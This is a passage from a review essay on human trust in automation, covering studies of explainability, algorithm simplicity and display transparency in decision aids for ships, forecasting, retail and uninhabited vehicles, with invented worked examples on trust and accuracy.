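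The second group also reported when they felt they understood the plant's two main systems. At that point, faith best predicted trust among those who felt they understood the heater, but feeling that they could count on the machine was still the best predictor among those who felt they understood the pump. These results do not show that understanding raised trust, because the study had so few people and no comparison group that lacked the understanding.

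### What understanding adds to experience

A simpler equation, invented for illustration, makes it easier to see where understanding could come in:

new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × observed capability

Trust and capability both range from 0 to 1. If an operator's trust starts at 0.50 and the controller's capability is 0.9, her trust rises to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70 over the first three batches. A colleague starts at 0.45 and won't use a controller he trusts less than 0.50, so he doesn't see how it performs and his trust stays at 0.45. If a display showed him that the controller would have achieved 0.9 on one batch, his trust would rise to 0.54 and he would start using it.

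Now suppose the controller treats all the milk correctly in four batches out of five, but only half of it in the fifth. The crew cleans the plant before every fifth batch, and afterwards a sensor reads wrongly. Average capability is still 0.9. If an operator doesn't know about the sensor, her trust will settle into a cycle. It will be lowest, at 0.85, after each bad batch, when four good ones are coming, and highest, at 0.94, just before the next bad one.

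An operator who knows about the sensor can expect 1.0 from an ordinary batch and 0.5 from one that follows a cleaning. Her trust averages 0.9, close to her colleague's, but it is right for each batch.

She could have learned the same pattern by watching, but it would have taken several cleanings. Because she knows the cause, she can predict the fault before the first bad batch, even if the crew cleans the plant on an unusual day. If she can compensate by hand for the bad sensor reading, a fault she understands may do little damage to her trust. She couldn't compensate this way for a random fault of the same size.

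### Does understanding create trust or replace it?

Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when the complexity of the automation "makes a complete understanding impractical". They also expect operators to trust algorithms they can understand. These claims are in tension, because if people use trust to make up for what they don't know, they should need it less as they learn more.

One view is that understanding replaces trust. By Lee and See's definition, trust requires uncertainty, so someone with perfect knowledge of a machine would rely on it without trusting it, as she would rely on a sum she had checked. They also remark that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured organisations, which is consistent with this view.

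But an operator can understand an algorithm completely without knowing what the machine will do. The officer knows the heading mode's one rule, but not whether the compass is accurate tonight or whether the steering gear will jam. Understanding removes her uncertainty about the rule, but she still has to trust the equipment. It can also give her a reason to trust it, for example if she knows that the compass gives a warning when it fails. The two halves of Lee and See's account are compatible as long as understanding is partial, which it nearly always is in practice.

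The philosophers Ferrario and Loi (2022) make a different objection in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They define trust in a machine as relying on it with little or no monitoring. In the fullest form of trust, the person also believes the machine is trustworthy and checks it less because of that belief. A doctor who wants to check a diagnostic system but isn't free to does not trust it in this fullest sense, even if she never checks it.

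If trusting a machine means relying on it without monitoring it, explanations foster trust only if they justify the belief that the machine is trustworthy and so lead people to check it less. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do neither for the person who uses the machine. Tests can establish how reliable a system is without any explanation. An explainable system tested on limited data deserves no more confidence than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. And a doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis is monitoring the system rather than trusting it.

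Ferrario and Loi give the example of a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about whether a patient has skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. An explanation then highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the system's answer, which are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation helped him distrust the system at the right moment, but it gives his patient more reason to trust the doctor and the system together. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations can support the public's trust in such a pair, because the public needs users who do not trust the system completely.

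Ferrario and Loi disagree with Lee and See partly because they define trust differently. If the highlighted area had been the lesion itself, the dermatologist would probably have felt more confident in the system's answer, so his trust would have risen by Lee and See's definition. By Ferrario and Loi's definition, he still lacked trust because he was checking the answer. A questionnaire and a count of how often he opened the explanation could therefore give opposite results.

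Another reply is that partial understanding can justify checking less. Ferrario and Loi's own example of justified trust is a doctor who checks a system very little because he has used it many times, learned its patterns of error and discussed its internal logic in depth with its engineers. Studying an explanation during a diagnosis is a form of monitoring, but what the doctor learned earlier lets him monitor less.

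In the pasteurisation plant, 20 out of 100 batches follow a cleaning and are bad. An operator who knows about the sensor can inspect those 20 and catch every bad batch, while one who inspects 20 at random will catch four on average. If the first operator used to inspect all 100, understanding the algorithm has cut her checking by 80% and so, by Ferrario and Loi's measure, raised her trust. If she used to inspect none, it has lowered her trust, which is justified because she was letting all 20 bad batches through.

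Ferrario and Loi could answer that the operator mainly needed test results. With separate records for batches after a cleaning, she would have known which ones to inspect, even if she had never heard of the sensor. That is true where such records exist, but they are less helpful when something changes. If the crew fits a sensor that cleaning does not affect, the old records no longer apply, and only someone who knows that cleaning affected the old sensor will see why.

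Her understanding could also be incomplete. Suppose very cold milk also spoils some ordinary batches. She has stopped inspecting ordinary batches, so she will miss every spoiled one, while a colleague who inspects at random will catch a few. Knowing about one fault justifies checking less only if she also has evidence that the batches she no longer inspects are good.

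## Do people trust a simpler algorithm more?

In 2004, Lee and See advised designers to simplify algorithms. Two decades later, Pharmer and colleagues wrote that research on transparency did not appear to have explicitly examined the simplicity of an aid's algorithm. To examine it, researchers have to change the algorithm, or at least how complicated people think it is. Few have done so, and most of those who did recorded whether people followed the advice, not whether they trusted it.

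### A rule of the road in a collision aid

Pharmer and colleagues expected simplicity to raise trust because of the binary bias, a preference for sorting things into two classes over judging them on a continuous scale. It is easier for a navigator to tell whether a turn breaks a rule than to work out which turn will leave more distance between two ships.

In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each steered a ship on a screen to avoid another ship. Sixteen seconds into each scenario, an aid called Caskade recommended a left turn, a right turn or no turn, and the student then had eight seconds to choose. Of the 40 scenarios, 32 required a turn. Caskade recommended the wrong direction in four of these, so its advice on turns was right 87.5% of the time. The students knew it made mistakes, but not how many.

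Caskade gave each turn a penalty from 0 to 1 on three counts: how close the ships would pass, how far the turn would take the student's ship off its line, and whether it broke the rules of the road. It recommended the turn with the lower total. Under the rules, the student's ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other. Suppose a left turn scores 0.2 for closeness, 0.1 for the detour and 1 for breaking the rule, while a right turn scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The left turn has the lower total, 1.3 against 1.5, so Caskade would recommend it even though it breaks the rule.

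Pharmer and colleagues compared their results with those of *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), which tested an earlier version of the aid. By Pharmer's account, that version was based on safety and efficiency but not the rules, and students often rejected its recommendations to turn left. In the new experiment, the algorithm included the "pass behind" rule, and the researchers told students so in the instructions. Students followed 72% of the correct turn recommendations, up from 66% in the earlier study, and 61% of the correct left-turn recommendations, up from 48%. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that students who know the algorithm includes the rule can infer that there is a good reason when the aid recommends breaking it.

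The evidence for this improvement is shaky. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pharmer and colleagues put the earlier study's compliance at 71% overall and 63% for left turns, and by those figures compliance barely changed. They also report in one place that safety improved and in another that it did not. Wickens and colleagues describe two experiments, and in the second the algorithm already included the rules of the road. The two sets of figures could come from those two experiments, but if so, it is unclear which experiment is the fair comparison.

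Even if compliance did rise, several changes could have caused it. The rule and the instructions changed together, and the two studies used separate samples of students. The first report of the experiment, *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021), also mentions new incentives, which may have given the students another reason to care about the rule.

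Adding the rule did not make the algorithm simpler, either, because it gave Caskade three things to weigh instead of two. The experiment is better described as a test of whether people comply more with an algorithm that contains a simple rule they already know. It can't show whether they trust such an algorithm more, because Pharmer and colleagues compared compliance and safety with the earlier study but not trust. Their students' average trust rating was 7.35 out of 10, but they reported no earlier rating for comparison.

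Students followed 68% of Caskade's wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in the earlier study, which suggests less misuse. That would fit Lee and See's advice well, but the difference may not be reliable because each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

In a second experiment, with 56 students, Pharmer and colleagues kept the algorithm the same and showed half the students Caskade's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The researchers also made the aid less reliable than before, particularly in the hard scenarios, where a left and a right turn were almost equally safe.

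| Scenario | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Compliance, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The percentages made no significant difference. Students who saw them followed 75% of the turn recommendations, compared with 72% for those who didn't. Average trust was 7.2 with the percentages and 8.1 without, and safety was similar. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

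The percentages also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. They were in the right order but spanned only 15 points, while the aid's real accuracy ran from 58% to 100%. A student who took them at face value had little reason to treat easy and hard scenarios differently. Students still complied less in hard scenarios, which Pharmer and colleagues attribute to what they learned from feedback about the aid's errors.

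Because trust and compliance were only loosely related in both experiments, a rise in compliance can't stand in for the missing comparison of trust.

### Two inputs or eight

Machine-learning researchers had already run a better controlled test of simplicity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Each model was a formula, short enough to print on the screen, that multiplied figures describing the apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results.

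The researchers varied whether the model used two facts about the apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its formula or only which facts went into it. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. The models therefore differed in complexity but not in accuracy, a comparison the ship experiments lacked.

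In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed its predictions best, so a simple, visible model was easier to understand. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the hidden eight-input model. On average, every group would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

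The closest proxy for trust was how confident people said they were that the model was right. On a five-point scale, the two-input formula scored a quarter of a point higher than the hidden eight-input model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices, this difference was no longer significant. A third experiment, with about 1,000 people, measured weight of advice and also found no significant difference between the two models. Understanding improved substantially in these experiments, but stated confidence rose slightly at best and reliance did not rise.

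The researchers also tested whether people could catch a serious error, using an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, even though a buyer who wanted one bedroom would have little use for them. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected the model's estimate less than people who could not.

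Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The numbers on the screen may have distracted people from the odd layout. People who could see the formula also tended to predict the model's inflated price correctly, so they had a high figure in mind when they made their own estimate. Those who could not see it wrongly assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they had a lower figure in mind.

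A fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports the explanation about distraction. People who saw the formula still corrected the error less, even though the researchers no longer asked anyone to guess the model's prediction. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. It was also not significant in the third experiment, in which people had priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

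Displaying the formula seems to have caused this problem, since the number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people caught errors. However, people who saw the eight-input formula were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, and they followed the model less closely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. It suggests that a short formula is better than a long one if operators are going to see it, but not that they trust a model more when they see a short formula than when the formula is hidden. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, likewise found no significant rise in use when they showed people how an interpretable model worked.

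People who used the two-input model could also see six facts that it ignored. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look crude. Doubts about what it left out could then have offset any trust that people gained by understanding it.

### When an algorithm looks too simple

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, tested such doubts directly. The 509 online participants looked at charts of past demand for ten products and forecast the next period's demand for each. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own.

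The researchers told one group nothing about the algorithm. They told a second group that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third that it was a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples. They also gave the third group the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. All three groups received the same numerical advice, so only their beliefs about its source could make the groups use it differently.

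| What participants learned about the algorithm | Understanding, self-rated from 1 to 7 | Weight of advice | Average error of final forecasts, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 49% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.4 | 36% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.6 | 56% | 107 |

Participants used the average of past demand least, although they understood it best. This was a mistake because demand for each product varied randomly around a fixed level, which makes that average the best available forecast. If they had accepted the algorithm's forecasts, their average error would have been 66 units.

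Participants who knew how the algorithm worked also rated whether it was complex enough for the job, from 1 (much too simple) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much too complex). Below 4, each point lower was associated with a drop of about 15 percentage points in weight of advice. Above 4, the rating made no significant difference. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, it no longer mattered which of the two algorithms a participant had read about. However, participants gave the ratings after they had finished forecasting, so some who had ignored the advice may have justified doing so by rating the algorithm as too simple.

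Lee and See's two conditions help explain this result. Knowing that the algorithm took an average made it easier to understand but also made it seem less capable. Another explanation is self-confidence. Someone who learns that the algorithm averages ten numbers may feel that she can do as well by looking at the chart. She would then rely on the algorithm less even if her opinion of it had not changed. Haubitz and colleagues measured how much people used the advice, not how much they trusted it, so they cannot separate these explanations.

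An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to measuring an attitude. In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues explained a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm to some participants but not others. The explanation helped people understand the algorithm better, but it also led them to value the advice less, use it less and perform worse.

Haubitz and colleagues also found this result outside forecasting, in an experiment with a class of operations management students. The students had to decide which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm chose the parts with the most value for their weight until it reached the limit, which gave the best possible answer in every round. About 95% of the students said they would like to know how an algorithm that advised them worked. But those who received an explanation followed the advice less often than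 those who did not. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the paper, reports a set of laboratory experiments on the same question, again with identical advice from simple and complex algorithms.

The advice in these experiments was as good as it could be, so people always did worse by using it less. If a simple algorithm missed something important, people would be right to doubt it, and explaining it might then help them avoid misusing it.

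It is unclear why simplicity reduced reliance here but not in the apartment experiments. One possible reason is that people in the first two apartment experiments saw the model's predictions beside real prices for ten practice apartments, so they could judge it by its record, while the forecasters did not learn the actual demand until the end. But this can't fully explain the difference, because people in the third apartment experiment had no such record, and the simple formula still had no significant effect on weight of advice. An apartment formula with two inputs may also look more sophisticated than an average.

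### Employees who overrode the simpler algorithm

A field experiment found similar behaviour among people doing their normal jobs. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees at a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

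Employees received half of their recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales and half from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus information such as promotions and holidays. When employees felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations than the simpler algorithm's, although the two performed about equally well. Brown reports that overruling the simpler algorithm led to more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue.

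To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simpler algorithm recommended something surprising, employees tried to work out why, and often made up a story linking its inputs to its answer. They then overruled the algorithm. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the employees thought they understood the processes better than they did.

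Suppose the weighted average recommends sending eight handbags to a store. An employee remembers that a snowstorm kept shoppers away last week, decides eight is too low and sends twelve. She may be right that the storm reduced sales but misjudge by how much. If the machine-learning model recommends eight, she cannot tell whether that number already accounts for the storm, so she has no obvious correction to make.

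The ship's officer could work out how far a current would push her ship in heading mode. The fashion employee knows what the algorithm leaves out, but not how much to adjust for it. So knowing a simple rule helps an operator override it only if she can also estimate the effect of what it leaves out.

The field experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity, because employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think this knowledge, combined with employees' inability to question the model, encouraged them to accept its recommendations. In Lee and See's terms, employees may have trusted the model by reputation. We don't know whether they would have accepted as many recommendations from an opaque model built by outsiders, or overruled as many from a simple one built by their colleagues.

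### Complex algorithms that people can predict

The case for simplifying an algorithm depends on people understanding simple algorithms better. They did with the apartment formulas and the demand forecasts, but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that this is not always true. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them anything about the algorithm. Participants then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher.

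Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict what an algorithm will do only if it meets three conditions. The algorithm must use an idea that comes readily to mind, people must be able to think of it as a single idea, and they must apply the idea in the same way as the algorithm. Participants predicted most accurately when an algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a large language model. When an algorithm failed any of the conditions, participants' predictions were close to chance, even if the algorithm only counted certain words.

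Simplifying an algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict what it will do. An algorithm that ranks posts by how often they contain "I", "me" or "my" is simple, but few readers would guess this rule from looking at the feed. Telling them the rule would make the algorithm easy to predict without changing it. Most readers could also predict whether a language model would classify a post as political, although none could follow its billions of calculations.

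Popowski and colleagues cite earlier research that links predictability to trust, but their own experiment measured prediction rather than trust. Their third condition also limits how far the result applies to decision aids. People can predict a feed that ranks posts as they would, but operators often need an aid because its judgement differs from theirs. An officer who knows that a collision aid looks for the safest turn may still be unable to predict its advice, because she can't work out which turn that is.

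### The cost of a less accurate aid

The studies above mostly compared equally accurate algorithms. Designers may have to give up some accuracy to make an algorithm simpler, which is why Lee and See suggested that a simpler but less capable machine may sometimes be better. Whether it is depends on how much accuracy the designer gives up and how much more often people follow the advice.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. An officer working alone makes the right decision 75% of the time. A simple aid is right 85% of the time, and she follows it in 95% of cases. A complex aid is right 92% of the time, but she follows it in only 70% of cases. When she does not follow an aid, she ignores it and decides for herself. Her overall accuracy is then:

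overall accuracy = share followed × aid's accuracy + share not followed × her own accuracy

With the simple aid, her overall accuracy is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 75% = 84.5%. With the complex aid, it is 0.70 × 92% + 0.30 × 75% = 86.9%, even though she ignores the aid in 30% of cases. The complex aid would do worse than the simple one only if she followed it less than about 56% of the time. At that rate, its 17-point advantage over her own judgement adds 9.5 points to her accuracy, the same gain she gets from the simple aid.

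This calculation assumes that she is equally likely to follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. She will do better than the formula predicts if she can tell good advice from bad, and worse if she tends to reject good advice. The table shows how much this could matter over 100 cases if her own accuracy stays at 75%.

| Aid | Cases she decides alone | Accuracy if these are unrelated to the aid's errors | Accuracy if they include as many of its errors as possible | Accuracy if they include none of its errors |
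|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| Complex | 30 | 86.9% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

The students in Pharmer's first experiment followed correct turn recommendations only slightly more often than wrong ones, 72% of the time compared with 68%. The gap was larger in the second experiment, where they followed about 75% of correct recommendations and 57% of wrong ones.

The best argument for the simple aid is that the officer might learn to recognise its errors. If she understood it so well that she ignored it in exactly the 15 cases where it was wrong, her accuracy would be 96.3%, higher than any figure in the table. She would follow the aid in 85% of cases instead of 95%, and only when it was right. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that she would learn this, because people who could see a two-input formula were worse at noticing its biggest mistake. A warning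 about unusual cases might help her more than a simpler algorithm would.

The example also assumes that people follow the simple aid more often, but studies by Haubitz and colleagues and by DeStefano and colleagues found that they follow it less often. If the officer followed the simple aid in 70% of cases and the complex one in 95%, her accuracy would be 82% with the simple aid and 91.2% with the complex one. A designer who simplified the aid to make it more acceptable would then have lowered its accuracy by seven points and made the officer less likely to follow it.

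## Do operators trust automation more when it shows its working?

Lee and See suggested that designers could simplify an algorithm, or leave it alone and show operators more of how it works. Researchers have tested the second option in simulated control rooms, vehicles and military operations. In the experiments that measured trust, most participants were students, and their trust usually rose a little. Researchers working with trained operators have looked more at performance, awareness and workload than at trust. US Army researchers did measure trained aviators' trust and found no reliable change.

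### What a display can reveal

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish automation whose workings people can see from automation that people don't notice, such as a phone network. They cite flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the second kind, because its developers meant it to work unnoticed in the background. Skraaning and colleagues call the software a design failure that led to significant loss of life. Human factors researchers normally use "transparency" to mean that people can see how the automation works.

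The best-known scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has three levels, and designers usually add each one to the level before. On the ship's track mode, they might look like this:

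| Level | What the display reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The automation's goals and intentions | Keeping to the middle of the channel |
| 2 | Its reasoning | Pointing 12 degrees to port because a two-knot current is pushing the ship to starboard |
| 3 | The outcome it projects | The ship will stay within 40 metres of the centre line for the next ten minutes |

Level 1 resembles what Lee and See called purpose, and level 2 resembles process. Level 3 gives the officer a forecast she can check against what the ship does. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that people and machines work well together only if people's trust is calibrated, so the model is not meant to increase trust either.

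Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the model's tests and thought it was too early to call the model validated. Different researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, so two "level 2" displays could show quite different information. The results on trust were also uneven. Some were compelling, but those reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

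### Students choosing uninhabited vehicles

A group at the University of Western Australia has since tested transparency repeatedly with much the same task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each ran 200 missions. On every mission, they chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, give each factor its stated weight, and adjust for conditions such as rain. An aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

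On half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave each factor. On the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account and how much it had added or subtracted for each. When the aid was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. If it left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol would be missing from its chart, and a student could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

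| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, self-rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, self-rated from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The rise in trust was statistically significant but modest, with a partial eta squared of 0.05, just below the 0.06 conventionally considered a medium effect. Trust also stayed below the middle of the scale. That seems reasonable, since the aid was right only 75% of the time and the students had picked the right vehicle on about 83% of practice missions without help.

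The rates in the table imply that students chose correctly on about 82.5% of missions with low transparency, no better than during practice, and about 86.5% with high transparency. Almost all of the gain came from accepting more good advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also found that high transparency made students more biased toward agreeing with the aid. This sounds like misuse, but it depends on how they calculated bias. They used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart from a general leaning toward one answer:

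sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of correct advice that students accepted, and F is the share of wrong advice they accepted. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A more negative bias means a stronger tendency to accept advice.

Using the averages in the table, H rises from 86% to 91% and F falls from 28% to 27%, so sensitivity rises from 1.66 to 1.95 and bias moves from −0.25 to −0.36. (Tatasciore and colleagues averaged individual students' scores and found that sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39.) The bias grew because students accepted much more of the good advice and only slightly less of the wrong advice. More worryingly, students caught hardly any more of the aid's mistakes, even though the fuller display exposed them. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara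 and colleagues, also on managing several uninhabited vehicles, however, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice.

### Does it help to know how confident the aid is?

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. These students were no more accurate overall than the others, and did not trust the aid significantly more. Pharmer and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from showing confidence percentages in their ship task.

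Participants did pay attention to the confidence labels. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues think these two shifts cancelled out.

The students were right about 83% of the time by themselves, so it was sensible to rely more on the aid when it was 90% accurate. Their acceptance and rejection rates imply that they chose correctly on 88% of these missions, and they would have reached 90% by always agreeing with the aid. When the aid was less confident, they chose correctly about 82% of the time, roughly the same as by themselves. The students could tell from the labels when to be careful, but not which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong. The fuller display could have helped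 them identify the wrong ones, but it helped no more on these missions than on the others.

### How much does trust change?

Four of the group's experiments compared trust under two fixed amounts of information. The results vary more than the 2024 paper alone would suggest.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of showing the working. One group of students saw the aid's final score for each vehicle on each factor, and another group also saw how the aid had arrived at those scores. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared medium and high transparency while also varying how reliable the aid was. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether students would do better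 if they could choose how much to see.

| Experiment | Students | Effect of more information on trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | About 190 | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 131 | Rose from 2.41 to 2.60 |
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2025 | 96 in this comparison | Rose from 2.14 to 2.57 |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment | 88 | Rise just missed significance (p = 0.051) |

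The largest rise in trust, in the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, came without a matching gain in judgement. Students who saw the calculations were not significantly better at choosing vehicles than those who saw only the results, and they were no better at telling whether the displayed information was accurate. However, they decided about four seconds faster and found the work less demanding. They may have trusted the system more because it was easier to use, which would fit Lee and See's view that trust depends on feelings as well as reasoning.

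Information of either kind improved students' choices only when the aid also recommended a vehicle. Yet students were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had no recommendation (94% compared with 93%), which suggests that they examined it a little more closely.

Reliability affected trust much more than the display did. In the 2023 experiment, students rated their trust in the more reliable aid at 3.14 and in the less reliable one at 2.30. That gap of 0.84 points is about twice the largest effect of transparency in the table. A designer who wants operators to trust an aid more would probably achieve more by making it right more often than by changing its display.

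Students also tended not to ask for extra information. In the two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025, students who could choose asked for high transparency on only 39% and 43% of missions, even though they did not have to wait for it. They asked for it more often on missions they thought were difficult. In the second experiment, they trusted the aid more when they had this choice than when they were limited to the sparse display, but they did not use its advice more accurately.

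Students in these two experiments were not significantly better overall at telling good advice from bad when transparency was high. In the last of the second experiment's three blocks, students with the detailed display did better than those with the sparse one. There was no such difference in the first block, so people may need practice before a detailed display helps them.

To make sense of the conflicting results, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up decisions, raised trust and increased agreement with the aid. The gain in accuracy again came from accepting good advice, not from rejecting bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another experiment with the vehicle task, also reports that transparency raised trust. It found no gain in accuracy from a message telling people to slow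 down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate.

These results are fairly convincing evidence that trust rose slightly on average among students doing this task. It is less clear whether their trust became more appropriate, because they rated it only after a whole block of missions, not separately for good and bad advice.

### Telling people why an aid might err

Designers can also explain a machine's weaknesses in general terms, without showing its working in each case. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid.

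Students who learned why the aid might make mistakes, for instance because a shadow can look like a human figure, trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

An explanation like this makes errors less surprising by giving the reason for them, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Shadows could fool one aid on 5% of slides and another on 40%, and the same explanation would be true of both. A student could still use the explanation well by doubting the aid whenever a slide contained a shadow shaped like a person. But if she became more forgiving of every error, her trust in the worse aid would rise when it should fall.

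This is the clearest case so far of transparency raising trust while making it less appropriate. It also suggests that any explanation of how automation works should include its past performance, which Lee and See recommend showing, since operators could have told the two aids apart immediately by their error rates.

### Licensed crews and ship navigators

Unlike students, trained operators have habits to unlearn and more to lose than a small bonus. They also usually supervise a running process instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time.

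In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear plant simulators. Transparency brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components, such as a valve. It did not bring them in the third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise designers not to assume that transparency that works for a component will also work for an automated agent.

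One possible reason is that an agent changes the operator's job. An operator who can see what a valve controller is doing still runs the plant much as before. When an agent carries out the procedure, she has to follow the agent's work, and the crew may have to divide its tasks differently. Showing her more of the agent's activity doesn't settle who should do which tasks.

Ship navigators benefited more consistently from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency, which determined how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

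More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. It also offset the effect of heavy traffic, which normally made the situation harder to understand. But navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided when the display also showed its reasoning. The researchers warn against carelessly extending transparency to situations where time is short.

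The Australian students, by contrast, decided faster with more information. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple symbols in their display, which spared the students some arithmetic. The navigators' display was also carefully designed. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, and developed the display in workshops with five. Reading a system's reasons may take longer than reading its conclusion, unless the reasons replace work the operator would otherwise do.

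The conclusions of the nuclear and maritime experiments are about performance and awareness, not trust. A navigator who understands a collision-avoidance system better might trust it either more or less, depending on what she has learned. Skraaning and colleagues also point out that trust has many sources unrelated to how transparent a machine is.

### Army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues did measure trust. They tested 24 army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks, all at the same time. The automation could take over any of these four tasks when its estimate of the aviator's workload crossed a threshold.

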